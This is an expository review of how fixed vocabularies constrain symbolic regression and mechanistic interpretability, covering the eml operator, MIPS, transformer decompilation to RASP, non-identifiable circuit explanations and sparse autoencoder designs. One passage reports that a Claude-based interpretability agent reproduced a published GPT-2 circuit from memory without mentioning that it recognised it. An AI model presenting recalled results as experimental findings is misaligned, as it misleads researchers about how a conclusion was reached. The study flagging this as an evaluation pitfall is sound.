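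The constant $c$ is negligible for an object that takes a million symbols to describe, but formulas in equation discovery are short. If formula $f$ is shorter than formula $g$ in language B, the theorem guarantees the same order in language A only when the gap is more than $2c$, because the change of language could lengthen $f$ by $c$ and shorten $g$ by $c$. In a language without a tanh operator, writing one hyperbolic tangent takes 13 symbols of six kinds, or $13\log 6 \approx 23$ nats. The two best potentials for inflation differ by only 0.9 nats, so the theorem does not guarantee the same order without tanh.

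The theorem also relies on being able to define a function such as tanh once and then use it by name. Programming languages allow this, but an expression tree has to spell the function out every time. In the 13-symbol form the argument appears four times, so $\tanh(\tanh x)$, which takes three symbols with tanh in the set, takes 61 without it. (A version with fitted constants avoids the copying, but the constants add to its complexity.) The difference in symbol count between two operator sets can therefore grow with the formula instead of staying below a constant.

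More data help because the misfit grows with the number of measurements, while the penalty for structure stays the same. Bartlett and colleagues simulated expansion data from the standard cosmological formula to see when that formula would rank first. With errors of about 20%, as in the 32 real measurements, it would take roughly 1,000 measurements. With errors of 5%, ten would be enough. With that much information, a difference of a few nats between operator sets would hardly matter, provided the sets can express the true formula.

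### One operator for everything

Odrzywołek argues that ordinary symbolic regression risks using an incomplete operator set, whereas his eml operator, $\exp(x) - \ln(y)$, and the constant 1 form a complete set by design.

Odrzywołek's result covers 36 items: eight constants and variables, 20 functions of one input, such as the square root and the sine, and eight operations on two inputs. He used a computer search to find a candidate construction for each item by matching numerical values, then checked the candidates symbolically and numerically and sketched a proof that the construction is complete. Some constructions have complex intermediate values even when the inputs and the answer are real.

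In *Diversity of EML-type operators*, Odrzywołek (2026) discusses later proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They support the result, although some statements about trigonometric functions need expressions that change with the input. He also answers critics who understood "elementary functions" in a broader algebraic sense that includes the solutions of all polynomial equations. The operator cannot express the solutions of a general fifth-degree equation, and he does not claim that it can.

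A program can express the calculator functions using eml, but the length of an eml formula is not a neutral measure of simplicity. The shortest eml formula for $e^x$ has three symbols and the shortest for $e^{e^x}$ has five, but $x - y$ takes 11, $x \times y$ takes 17 and $x + y$ takes 19. A program that ranked equations by eml length would therefore treat a double exponential as simpler than a sum, and few scientists would agree with that ranking.

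Odrzywołek lists five relatives of eml, including $\mathrm{edl}(x,y) = e^x/\ln y$, which works with the constant $e$. With eml, subtraction takes 11 symbols and division 17. With edl, division takes 11, as $\mathrm{edl}(\ln x, e^y)$ with the logarithm and exponential written out, and the most direct form of subtraction takes 13. Switching from eml to edl would therefore make division shorter than subtraction, so someone still has to choose which universal operator to use.

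The eml operator also makes the search harder. An exhaustive search that stopped at ten symbols would miss all four arithmetic operations. Addition is one of about 287 million eml formulas with 19 symbols in $x$, $y$ and 1.

Training an eml tree by gradient descent avoids the enumeration, but earlier tests found that it rarely works for deep trees. One likely difficulty is that the operator responds very unevenly to its two inputs. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that the slope is $e^a$ for the first input, $a$, and $-1/b$ for the second, $b$. At $a = 5$ the slope is 148, and at $b = 100$ it is −0.01, so the training signal can become very large along one branch of the tree and nearly zero along another. Odrzywołek cites a study of more than 12,000 training runs on trees three levels deep, in which recovery of the same target ranged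 from 0% to 100% depending on how the tree was arranged and trained.

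## Programs extracted from small neural networks with a fixed set of operations

The same limit appears when researchers try to explain a trained neural network. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and training adjusts the numbers used in those steps, called weights, until the outputs are right. Training doesn't produce a description of the method the network uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find one by working out what each part of the network computes. They can read every number inside a network exactly and change any of them to see what happens, which isn't possible with a physical system such as a pendulum. But they still have to write the explanation in some vocabulary, usually one chosen in advance.

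### From a recurrent network to Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe MIPS, a program that turns small networks into Python code without human help. The networks are recurrent, meaning that they read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers, called the hidden state, as a memory. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the $i$th item, $\mathbf{h}_i$ the hidden state after reading it and $\mathbf{y}_i$ the output, then

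$$\mathbf{h}_i = f(\mathbf{h}_{i-1}, \mathbf{x}_i), \qquad \mathbf{y}_i = g(\mathbf{h}_i).$$

MIPS trains networks of different sizes on a task and looks for the smallest that makes no mistakes. Very different weights can produce the same behavior, because a network can stretch or rotate its hidden state and undo the change later. MIPS therefore simplifies the weights by converting them to a standard form with many zeros and ones, and rounding any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

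The next step assumes that the hidden state stores either bits or whole numbers. For a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fall into four tight clusters, which can represent two bits. Here the bits are the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labeling the four clusters with two bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For a network that adds the last two numbers in a list, the hidden states form a slanted grid, which MIPS converts to pairs of whole numbers. In one dimension, for example, if the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values are $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5.

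After this step, $f$ and $g$ are lookup tables, and MIPS runs symbolic regression on them. For bits it can always write a formula, because any table of zeros and ones can be written as a list of the input combinations that give 1. For whole numbers it first tries a linear formula, then searches all formulas of up to six symbols. The two-input operations are +, −, × and the remainder after division. The one-input operations include adding 1, subtracting 1, changing the sign, taking the absolute value and testing for zero.

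For binary addition, MIPS returned the method that children learn in school. Each step uses the next two digits and the carry. The new digit is 1 when an odd number of these three are 1, and the new carry is 1 when at least two of them are. The researchers used a program verifier to prove that the code is correct for every pair of ten-digit inputs.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving a task meant producing code that made no mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the 62 from examples alone. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

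### Why the other 30 tasks failed

Michaud and colleagues dropped every task on which they could not train a perfect network, so all 30 failures happened while MIPS was extracting a program from a working network.

They describe two main causes of failure. In three tasks, the network reports the most common number in a list so far and keeps a continuously varying quantity in memory, but the method assumes that memory holds bits or whole numbers. In another task, the network computes $|a| - |b|$ from the last two numbers and stores something close to a grid, but noise puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no formula matches the table exactly. The operations were sufficient for this task, since $|a| - |b|$ takes only five symbols.

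The paper does not explain each of the other 26 failures, but its details narrow down the causes for several. MIPS solved the task of adding numbers modulo 3 with the formula $(b + a)\,\%\,3$, where % is the remainder. It failed for modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which need the same operations with a different constant. The difference seems to lie in the networks, since the smallest one found for modulo 3 had a single number in its hidden state, while those for modulo 4 to 8 had 2, 3, 4, 4 and 67. The modulo 8 network probably does not store its total, which is between 0 and 7, as one integer.

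Detecting even numbers is similar. The program needs only to test whether the remainder after division by 2 is zero, which takes four symbols, but the smallest network had a hidden state of five numbers and a layer 163 neurons wide. The network evidently computes something other than this short formula, and MIPS can extract only what the network does.

Another failure seems to come from a shortage of computing time. MIPS solved the parity task, which asks whether the number of ones is odd, for the last three bits but not for the last four. MIPS is supposed to try every possible labeling of its clusters. Three bits make eight clusters with 40,320 labelings, while four bits make 16 clusters with about 21 trillion.

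Missing operations are the likely cause for only a few tasks. The list has no square root, and a formula that recognizes perfect squares without one would have to spell them out, far beyond six symbols. The running maximum may be another. Its usual formula is

$$\max(a, x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a + x + |a - x|\right),$$

which takes eight symbols even before the halving. (The paper lists one further operation, labeled H, without defining it, so a shorter formula may exist.) The network for this task had one number in its hidden state and no measurable test error, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Its neurons compute $\max(0, z)$, and with that function on the list the running maximum would take six symbols. If H is something else, MIPS lacked the one operation that the network was built from.

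Even the successful programs can be hard to recognize. The code for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each number and returns 884 minus the result. The code for the AND of two bits uses a six-clause formula where "c and d" would do. Both programs give correct answers, but each uses one of many possible labelings of the same hidden states.

### Translating transformers into a small language

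Transformers, the networks behind current language models, read a string of tokens (words, characters or numbers) and keep a list of numbers for each position. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers process each position separately. RASP is a programming language from 2021 whose instructions mirror these operations.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two earlier uses of RASP: compiling a RASP program into a transformer, and training a network with its weights restricted to those that correspond to some valid RASP program. In both cases RASP's vocabulary is sufficient by construction, but the result does not show whether an ordinary network works this way.

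Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, went in the other direction and translated normally trained transformers into a dialect that they call D-RASP. A program starts with the token and the position number at every place in the string, and it has four instructions:

- *Select* gives a score $\alpha(i, s)$ to every pair of positions, which determines how much position $i$ draws from an earlier position $s$.
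- *Aggregate* averages a variable $w$ over the positions so far, with weights that depend on the scores.
- *Element-wise operation* applies some function to the variables at each position separately.
- *Project* turns a variable into a score for each possible next token.

The average in the second instruction is

$$v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} a_{i,s}\, w(s), \qquad a_{i,s} = \frac{e^{\alpha(i,s)}}{\sum_{s' \le i} e^{\alpha(i,s')}}.$$

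A three-line program finds the most frequent letter in a string. If all scores are equal, aggregating the tokens gives the share of each letter, which for "abac" is a half for "a" and a quarter each for "b" and "c". The program projects these shares onto the output and predicts the letter with the largest share.

Huang and colleagues prove that these instructions can express any GPT-2-type transformer as a D-RASP program with identical behavior, provided that a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalization in the network. Layer normalization rescales the numbers at each position by how spread out they are.

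The exact program is usually far too long to read. For the most frequent letter, a one-layer network gives a program of 56 lines and a four-layer network gives one of 16,201,616. The method therefore deletes every line it can without changing the output much, which reduces both programs to the same three lines.

It then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with entries from a hand-written library. One entry selects positions with the same token, and another selects the previous position. The translation succeeds if, on at least 90% of random inputs, the program gives the same answers as the network at every position that counts.

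### Networks that did not translate

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. Earlier theory suggested that a network that handles longer strings than it was trained on probably uses a short RASP program. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested parentheses. For each task, the table counts only the network that did best on longer strings.

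| Tasks | Coped with longer strings | Of these, translated | Did not cope | Of these, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic problems | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Choosing the best network for each task makes the method look more reliable than it is for an arbitrary network. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks in the first row, all of one design but with different random seeds. The method translated 56 of the 80 networks. It translated all ten for three tasks, including sorting, but only one of ten for counting from one number to another.

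Huang and colleagues argue that a network that fails on longer strings probably relies on rules of thumb that no short program can express, and that failing to translate it is a finding about the network. They checked six such networks by requiring a match only on short strings, where the networks were nearly perfect. Three became translatable. The other three still matched almost nothing once the layer normalization was fixed, so their computation seems complicated even on short strings.

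This argument does not cover the five formal-language networks that made no errors at any tested length but still did not translate into programs. One of them handles parentheses nested up to three deep, although the networks for depths two, four and twelve all translated. The program for depth four compares the shares of opening and closing parentheses. It allows a closing parenthesis only if more have been opened than closed, and another opening parenthesis only while the difference is below four. The same program with a limit of three would solve the depth-three task, but the network for that task depended on its layer normalization in a way that no fixed rescaling could reproduce.

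A short program in the language could do the task, but the trained network used something the language lacks. A reader who saw only the failed translation could mistake this coverage gap for a tangled network. Huang and colleagues also tried pruning the untranslatable networks with their layer normalization left in, and most remained dense, so the gap is probably not the whole explanation.

Another of the five handles strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. In theory, a closely related dialect of RASP cannot express this rule. The researchers suspect that the network scored perfectly because the test was easy.

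The library of simple entries covered much less than the language did. In the published programs, it replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations. The method leaves the rest as tables of numbers or unnamed functions that a person has to interpret. In the sorting program, for example, one function without a library match takes a spread-out list of candidate numbers and returns the strongest one, which the researchers worked out by testing it on twelve sample inputs. A general instruction set that allows arbitrary functions avoids forcing a wrong label onto a component, but it leaves part of the explanation to the reader.

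### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A successful translation shows that one program matches the network, but others may match it equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means only one explanation passes the tests for a good one.

The networks were small enough for a computer to list nearly all the candidate explanations. The main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Explanations could use only logic gates such as AND and OR. Even XOR can be written in several ways with these gates. One formula is 1 when at least one input is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. Another is 1 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the second is 1 and the first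 is 0.

Méloux and colleagues tested the two usual ways of explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers after everything else is removed, and then interpret its neurons. In the XOR network, 85 circuits gave perfect answers. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron so that its values split consistently into zeros and ones. The circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

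The other way starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results. Researchers test a match by copying the activations of those neurons from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both passed the test perfectly, and there were 159 different ways in total to match them to the network.

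Part of the reason is that XOR has only four possible inputs. Apart from small noise, a neuron's values fall into at most four groups, and there are up to seven ways to divide four groups into zeros and ones. The data vary too little to tell the candidates apart, much as measurements of a circular orbit cannot show whether gravity or a spring supplies the force.

The number of explanations fell somewhat when one network had to compute several logic functions at once, but it leveled off after four functions. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. No network had only one circuit interpretation.

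If anything, these counts are too low, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits and assumed that each gate sits in one neuron. The study shows a problem that remains even though logic gates can express any computation on bits. Adding more kinds of operation would add explanations without removing any.

Preferring simpler explanations might narrow the choice, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation. They ask why an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one because it uses one more neuron. Huang and colleagues had more encouraging results. Their ten networks for finding the most frequent letter had seven different pruned circuits but all gave the same three-line program, because a program does not record which layer or attention head performs each operation. Extracting a program therefore removes differences in location but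 not differences between algorithms, and in the XOR network two algorithms passed every test.

Several explanations can fit the same network, and whether that matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it, and that physics also has different formulations that make identical predictions. Finding out which algorithm the network actually uses requires stricter tests. The networks they studied are tiny, and there is little evidence about larger ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers have only three neurons each.

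### Language-model agents as explainers

People can inspect only so many components, so researchers have begun using language-model agents to run experiments on a network and record what each part does. An agent does not need a fixed list of mechanisms because it can describe a component in ordinary words, so in principle it could name something that no library contains.

The evidence so far mostly shows agents repeating known mechanisms. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examined an agent based on Anthropic's language model Claude, using circuits that people had already explained. One of them, published in 2022, is a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. When asked to list the parts of this circuit without running any experiments, Claude gave the exact layers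 and attention heads and the published function of each. It had not mentioned recognizing the circuit during its analysis. On other tasks, where it showed no sign of knowing the published result, it could often guess functions much like the published ones.

The agent did real work, including forming hypotheses and testing them on new sentences. But agreement with a published circuit cannot show whether the agent found the answer through its experiments or remembered it. The problem is worse because only a few circuits are well studied. The study recommends testing explicitly for memorization before comparing an agent's findings with published ones. The same doubt arose with language models that propose terms for equations, where a fixed library solved most of the benchmark without any scientific knowledge.

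*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a newer benchmark that again uses a fixed list. It contains 84 small circuits with 163 components in all. For each component, the agent chooses one of five roles (mapper, aggregator, combiner, router or indicator) and adds a note in its own words. The agent also describes the task the whole circuit performs.

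The five roles make answers easy to grade, but an agent cannot use them to report a sixth kind of mechanism. It could describe something new in the free notes, if the grader accepts an answer that differs from the expected one. The roles are also unevenly distributed, with 72 mappers among the 163 components, so an agent that always chose "mapper" would be right 44% of the time.

To test whether an agent can name an unfamiliar mechanism, researchers would need networks whose workings they know but nobody has published. They could make these by compiling new RASP programs into transformers, so the agent could not have memorized the answers. This would not test whether the agent can name mechanisms outside RASP, because a compiled network contains only what the language can express.

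## Neural network explanations that changed with the analyst's assumptions

In 2023, two teams analyzed small networks of the same design, trained on the same task, and published different explanations of them. One team described the weights in terms of matrices, the other in terms of sets of inputs that produce the same response in a neuron. A third team showed in 2024 that both descriptions fit the individual neurons, but neither explains how the neurons together produce the right answer.

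### Networks that combine shuffles

The networks learned to combine the elements of a group. A group is a collection of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. One operation must change nothing, and each operation must have one that undoes it. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group called $S_5$, in which the order of operations can matter. Swapping the top two cards of ABCDE and then moving the top card to the bottom gives ACDEB, but doing them in the opposite order gives CBDEA.

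Write $xy$ for shuffle $y$ followed by shuffle $x$. The network receives $x$ and $y$ and must name the single shuffle with the same effect. There are 14,400 pairs, and a network typically sees 40% of them in training. It gives every candidate answer $z$ a score,

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_i u_i(z)\,\max\bigl(0,\; l_i(x) + r_i(y)\bigr),$$

and picks the candidate with the highest one. Each term of the sum is one neuron, and the function that replaces negative numbers with zero is known as ReLU. A neuron therefore consists of three lists of 120 numbers, $l_i$, $r_i$ and $u_i$. (Some networks also add a constant to each candidate's score.) Anyone can read these lists, but they look like noise until someone guesses what kind of pattern to look for.

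### The matrix account

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked for matrices. One can write a shuffle of five cards as a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones that records where each card moves. Multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, counts the cards that stay put, so it equals 5 only when no card moves.

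A representation is an assignment of matrices that respects the group in this way. The five-by-five tables reduce to four-by-four matrices, which form the "standard" representation. The "sign" representation is a single number, 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. $S_5$ has seven basic representations, and every list of 120 numbers is a combination of their matrix entries.

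Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices of $x$ and $y$, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the inverse of $z$'s matrix, and uses the trace as the score. With the standard representation, this score is the number of cards that $xy$ and $z$ put in the same place, minus one, so the right answer always has the highest score.

There was considerable evidence for this explanation. Two patterns, one from the sign representation and one from the standard representation, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores. The lists $l_i$ and $r_i$ lay almost entirely in the 17 of 120 dimensions that belong to these two representations. When the researchers deleted the part of the neurons' output that matched the standard matrix of $xy$, the network's loss (the error that training reduces) rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 that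 random guessing gives. They found the same kind of structure in networks of two designs trained on seven groups.

They did not explain how a layer of neurons could multiply matrices when each neuron only adds two numbers and cuts off negative results. In the neurons that handled the standard representation, 12.1% of the variation matched neither $x$, $y$ nor $xy$. Removing this part did no harm, so they guessed that it was a by-product of multiplying with ReLU. They were also puzzled that networks learned the standard representation more often than "sign-standard", another set of four-by-four matrices.

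### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks for $S_5$ and 100 for shuffles of six cards. They noticed that the 120 numbers in a neuron's list $l_i$ took only a few distinct values, and that the shuffles sharing a value formed a recognizable set. For example, the 24 shuffles that leave the fifth card in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside $S_5$. The 24 shuffles that move the fifth card to the third place form a coset of that subgroup. There are five such sets, one for each place the fifth card can go.

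A neuron can use these sets to check where a card ends up, for example whether the fifth card ends up on top. Shuffle $y$ moves the fifth card to some place $k$, and shuffle $x$ then moves the card at some place $j$ to the top. The neuron gives $x$ the number 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for $j$ from 1 to 5, and gives $y$ the number −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for $k$ from 1 to 5. The two numbers add up to zero only when $j = k$, which is when the fifth card ends up on top. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and favors candidates that put the fifth card elsewhere. There are 25 combinations of a card and a place, enough to identify every shuffle.

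More than 99.2% of the neurons concentrated on cosets to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that showed no such concentration did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 networks for $S_5$, and the other two still reached 98% and 99%.

Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices, except for the one-number sign representation. They found that the networks in effect count the cosets that $xy$ and $z$ share, which also explains the earlier evidence about scores. For the sets described above, that count is the number of cards that $xy$ and $z$ put in the same place. The matrix account predicts the same number minus one, so the score pattern that had seemed to confirm it fits both accounts.

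### Combining the two

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, examined what the coset account leaves unexplained. Many choices of numbers cancel when $j = k$, and some would make a useless network. The account also gives little information about the output lists $u_i$ and none about the constants added to the scores.

The researchers found that the neurons work in sets. The simplest set for $S_5$ has 25 neurons, one for each combination of a card $q$ and a place $p$. All 25 use the same five numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_5$, which add up to zero (for example, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4). If $y$ moves card $q$ to place $k$ and $x$ fills place $p$ from place $j$, the neuron's activation is $\max(0, a_j - a_k)$. The neuron subtracts this activation from the score of every candidate that puts card $q$ in place $p$, and adds a quarter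 of it to every other candidate's score.

This is enough to show that the network is right. The correct answer puts card $q$ in place $p$ only when $j = k$, and then the activation is zero, so it never loses points. Take a wrong answer $z$, and for each of the five cards, look at the neuron for the place where $z$ puts that card. The five differences $a_j - a_k$ add up to zero, because $j$ and $k$ each run through all five places. If the $a$'s are all different, the differences are not all zero, so at least one is positive, and $z$ loses points there.

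In matrix terms, the five numbers come from five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and the standard matrices permute these vectors. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set, after the usual letter for a representation. They proved that a list of 120 numbers has this form exactly when it belongs to a single representation and is constant on cosets. Each earlier team had found one of these two properties.

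The circuit also accounts for the unexplained 12.1%. Take the example neuron above, average over all pairs of shuffles, and split its variation as Chughtai and colleagues did:

| Part of the neuron's activation | Measured in the network | Example neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on $x$ alone | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Depends on $y$ alone | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Depends on $xy$ alone | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Left over | 12.1% | 10.6% |

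They guessed correctly that a neuron that subtracts two numbers and cuts off negative results leaves a remainder of about this size. The number of vectors probably explains the other puzzle. The smallest ρ-set for the sign-standard representation has ten vectors instead of five, so its circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Proving how accurate a network is

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and finds the margin by which its correct answers outscore the alternatives. Because the idealized network treats all pairs of shuffles alike, running it on one pair is enough. The program then calculates, for every pair, a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. The real network must also be right wherever the margin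 exceeds this limit, so a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

The researchers trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Trying all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds per network and showed 100% accuracy. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, because it guaranteed almost perfect accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest. The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network, even when the researchers trained networks without the added constants that it ignores. They report no separate figure for the matrix account, which does not specify how the multiplication works.

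Of the 100 networks, 45 did not follow the ρ-set explanation. In some of these, the five numbers differed from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the 25 combinations were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. The explanation also did not fit 48% of the networks for shuffles of four cards and 78% of those for another group, $A_5$. All the $S_5$ networks still had both patterns that the earlier teams described, so a researcher who stopped at either pattern would have counted the 45 exceptions as explained.

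Wu and colleagues point out that a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, since they may have been too pessimistic in turning it into a proof. Their other test is more damaging to the evidence for cosets. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in several ways and found that accuracy changed as the coset account predicted. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to networks that add numbers modulo 53. The coset account cannot apply to these networks because 53 is prime, so the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero.

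| Alteration | Accuracy, five-card shuffles | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the lists for $x$ and $y$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of both lists | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the signs of one list | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

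Replacing $\max(0, v)$ with the absolute value had seemed the most telling alteration. It lowered the loss, which Stander and colleagues considered a strange property that the matrix account does not predict. It also lowered the loss in the modulo 53 case, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain this by noting that $\max(0, v)$ equals half of $v$ plus half of $|v|$. In their circuit the $v$ terms cancel across neurons, so switching to the absolute value only doubles the activations and makes the network more confident in answers that were already right.

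### Later work on these networks

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) loosens the definition of a coset so that it applies to groups such as addition modulo 53. In networks trained on such groups, a neuron responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that would be a coset if the group had a suitable subgroup. Researchers had earlier described networks for modular addition as using one of two circuits, nicknamed the clock and the pizza, and this study treats both as versions of one method. An account limited to exact cosets cannot explain addition modulo a prime, but one that allows approximate cosets covers all the network designs in the study.

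Other researchers have asked why networks learn representations at all. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, from almost any random starting point, training drives each neuron toward a single representation. The neuron's three lists then reduce to very simple matrices, each proportional to the product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had measured much the same relation in their networks. The proof assumes that neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. It also assumes that training covers the whole table of pairs, so it can't explain how a network generalizes to pairs it has not seen. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) also follows how representations emerge during training, in networks that combine more than two elements, and treats the 2024 work as having unified the matrix and coset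 accounts.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used the representations to predict, before training, where the lists $l_i$ and $r_i$ should end up. These networks memorize their training pairs early and learn to answer new ones much later, a delay known as grokking. The researchers proved that the symmetry of the task leaves only combinations of complete representations as candidates. For $S_5$, the two smallest candidates each have 16 of the 120 dimensions.

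When Jeong and colleagues confined the lists to such a subspace from the start, the median step at which networks reached 95% accuracy on new pairs fell from 64,050 to 150. When they confined networks to representations that cannot distinguish all the elements, accuracy stopped at a limit they had calculated beforehand. For example, the sign representation only separates even shuffles from odd ones, which leaves 60 possible answers and limits accuracy to one in 60.

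This is the strongest evidence that representations are a suitable vocabulary here, because the researchers derived them from the task rather than from a trained network. It doesn't show how the neurons use the lists, and the theory doesn't predict which of the two tied candidates a network will learn.

### The shapes that sparse autoencoders assume

Nobody can derive a vocabulary from the task for a network that processes language or images, because there is no table of right answers to start from. Researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to learn the vocabulary. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of numbers that the first network holds at one layer, its activations. The autoencoder computes

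$$\mathbf{z} = g(W^\top\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_d.$$

The first step, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is active, and the function $g$ sets most of these values to zero. The second step rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the columns of $D$, the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights so that $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is close to $\mathbf{x}$ while keeping few features active. Researchers have found features in language models that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to Hebrew script.

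The dictionary is learned in training, but a person chooses $g$. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that this choice fixes the shape of the region in which a feature can be active. If a concept's examples do not fill a region of that shape, no single feature can match the concept. They compared three common designs with a new one, SpaDE.

| Design | When a feature is active | What it assumes about concepts |
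|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its weighted sum of the activations is above a threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from all others |
| JumpReLU | The same, but values just above the threshold do not shrink toward zero | The same |
| TopK | Its weighted sum is among the $k$ largest | Concepts differ in direction, and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | The activations are close to its reference point, compared with other features' points | Distance separates concepts |

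SpaDE measures the squared distance from $\mathbf{x}$ to each feature's reference point and converts these distances into weights that add up to 1. With a scaling factor of 1, squared distances of 1, 1.2 and 5 give weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The number of active features can therefore vary between inputs, whereas TopK always allows the same number.

Their simplest test used clusters of points in a plane, some near the center and others farther out, with each cluster standing for a concept. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature can only be active on one side of a straight line, so if it is active on a cluster inside the triangle formed by three others, it is also active on at least one of those three. The researchers scored features with F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. A feature that is active on the right cluster and on two others of equal size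 scores 0.5. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on an outer cluster but never above 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

A second test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK reconstructed a cluster with an error below 20% of its variance only if $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. Any single $k$ is therefore larger than some concepts need or too small for others. The other three designs used more features for the larger clusters, although ReLU and JumpReLU features sometimes responded to several clusters when the researchers allowed many active features.

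The researchers then tested real activations, first from small transformers they had trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. They found that parts of speech occupy different numbers of dimensions, as in the second test. SpaDE's best features matched the parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU's and JumpReLU's scored lower. For photographs of ten kinds of objects processed by the vision network DINOv2, SpaDE had the best-matching features in every class and perfect ones for four, including French horns and gas pumps.

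Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE around the two properties they tested, so its success is not surprising. They don't claim that it is the best design in general, and it sometimes split one concept into several features. All the tests used concepts that exclude each other, but concepts can overlap, as when a sentence is about both a bridge and a city. In the photograph test, the analysts also supplied the classes. A feature that matches "gas pump" perfectly is evidence that the activations separate gas pumps from the other classes, but the network may not use that class as a unit in its computation.

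### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts span more than one direction. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle in a two-dimensional plane. A dictionary could cover that plane with two perpendicular directions and their opposites, since features can't have negative strengths. But *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that the standard training objective favors adding more directions inside such a plane.

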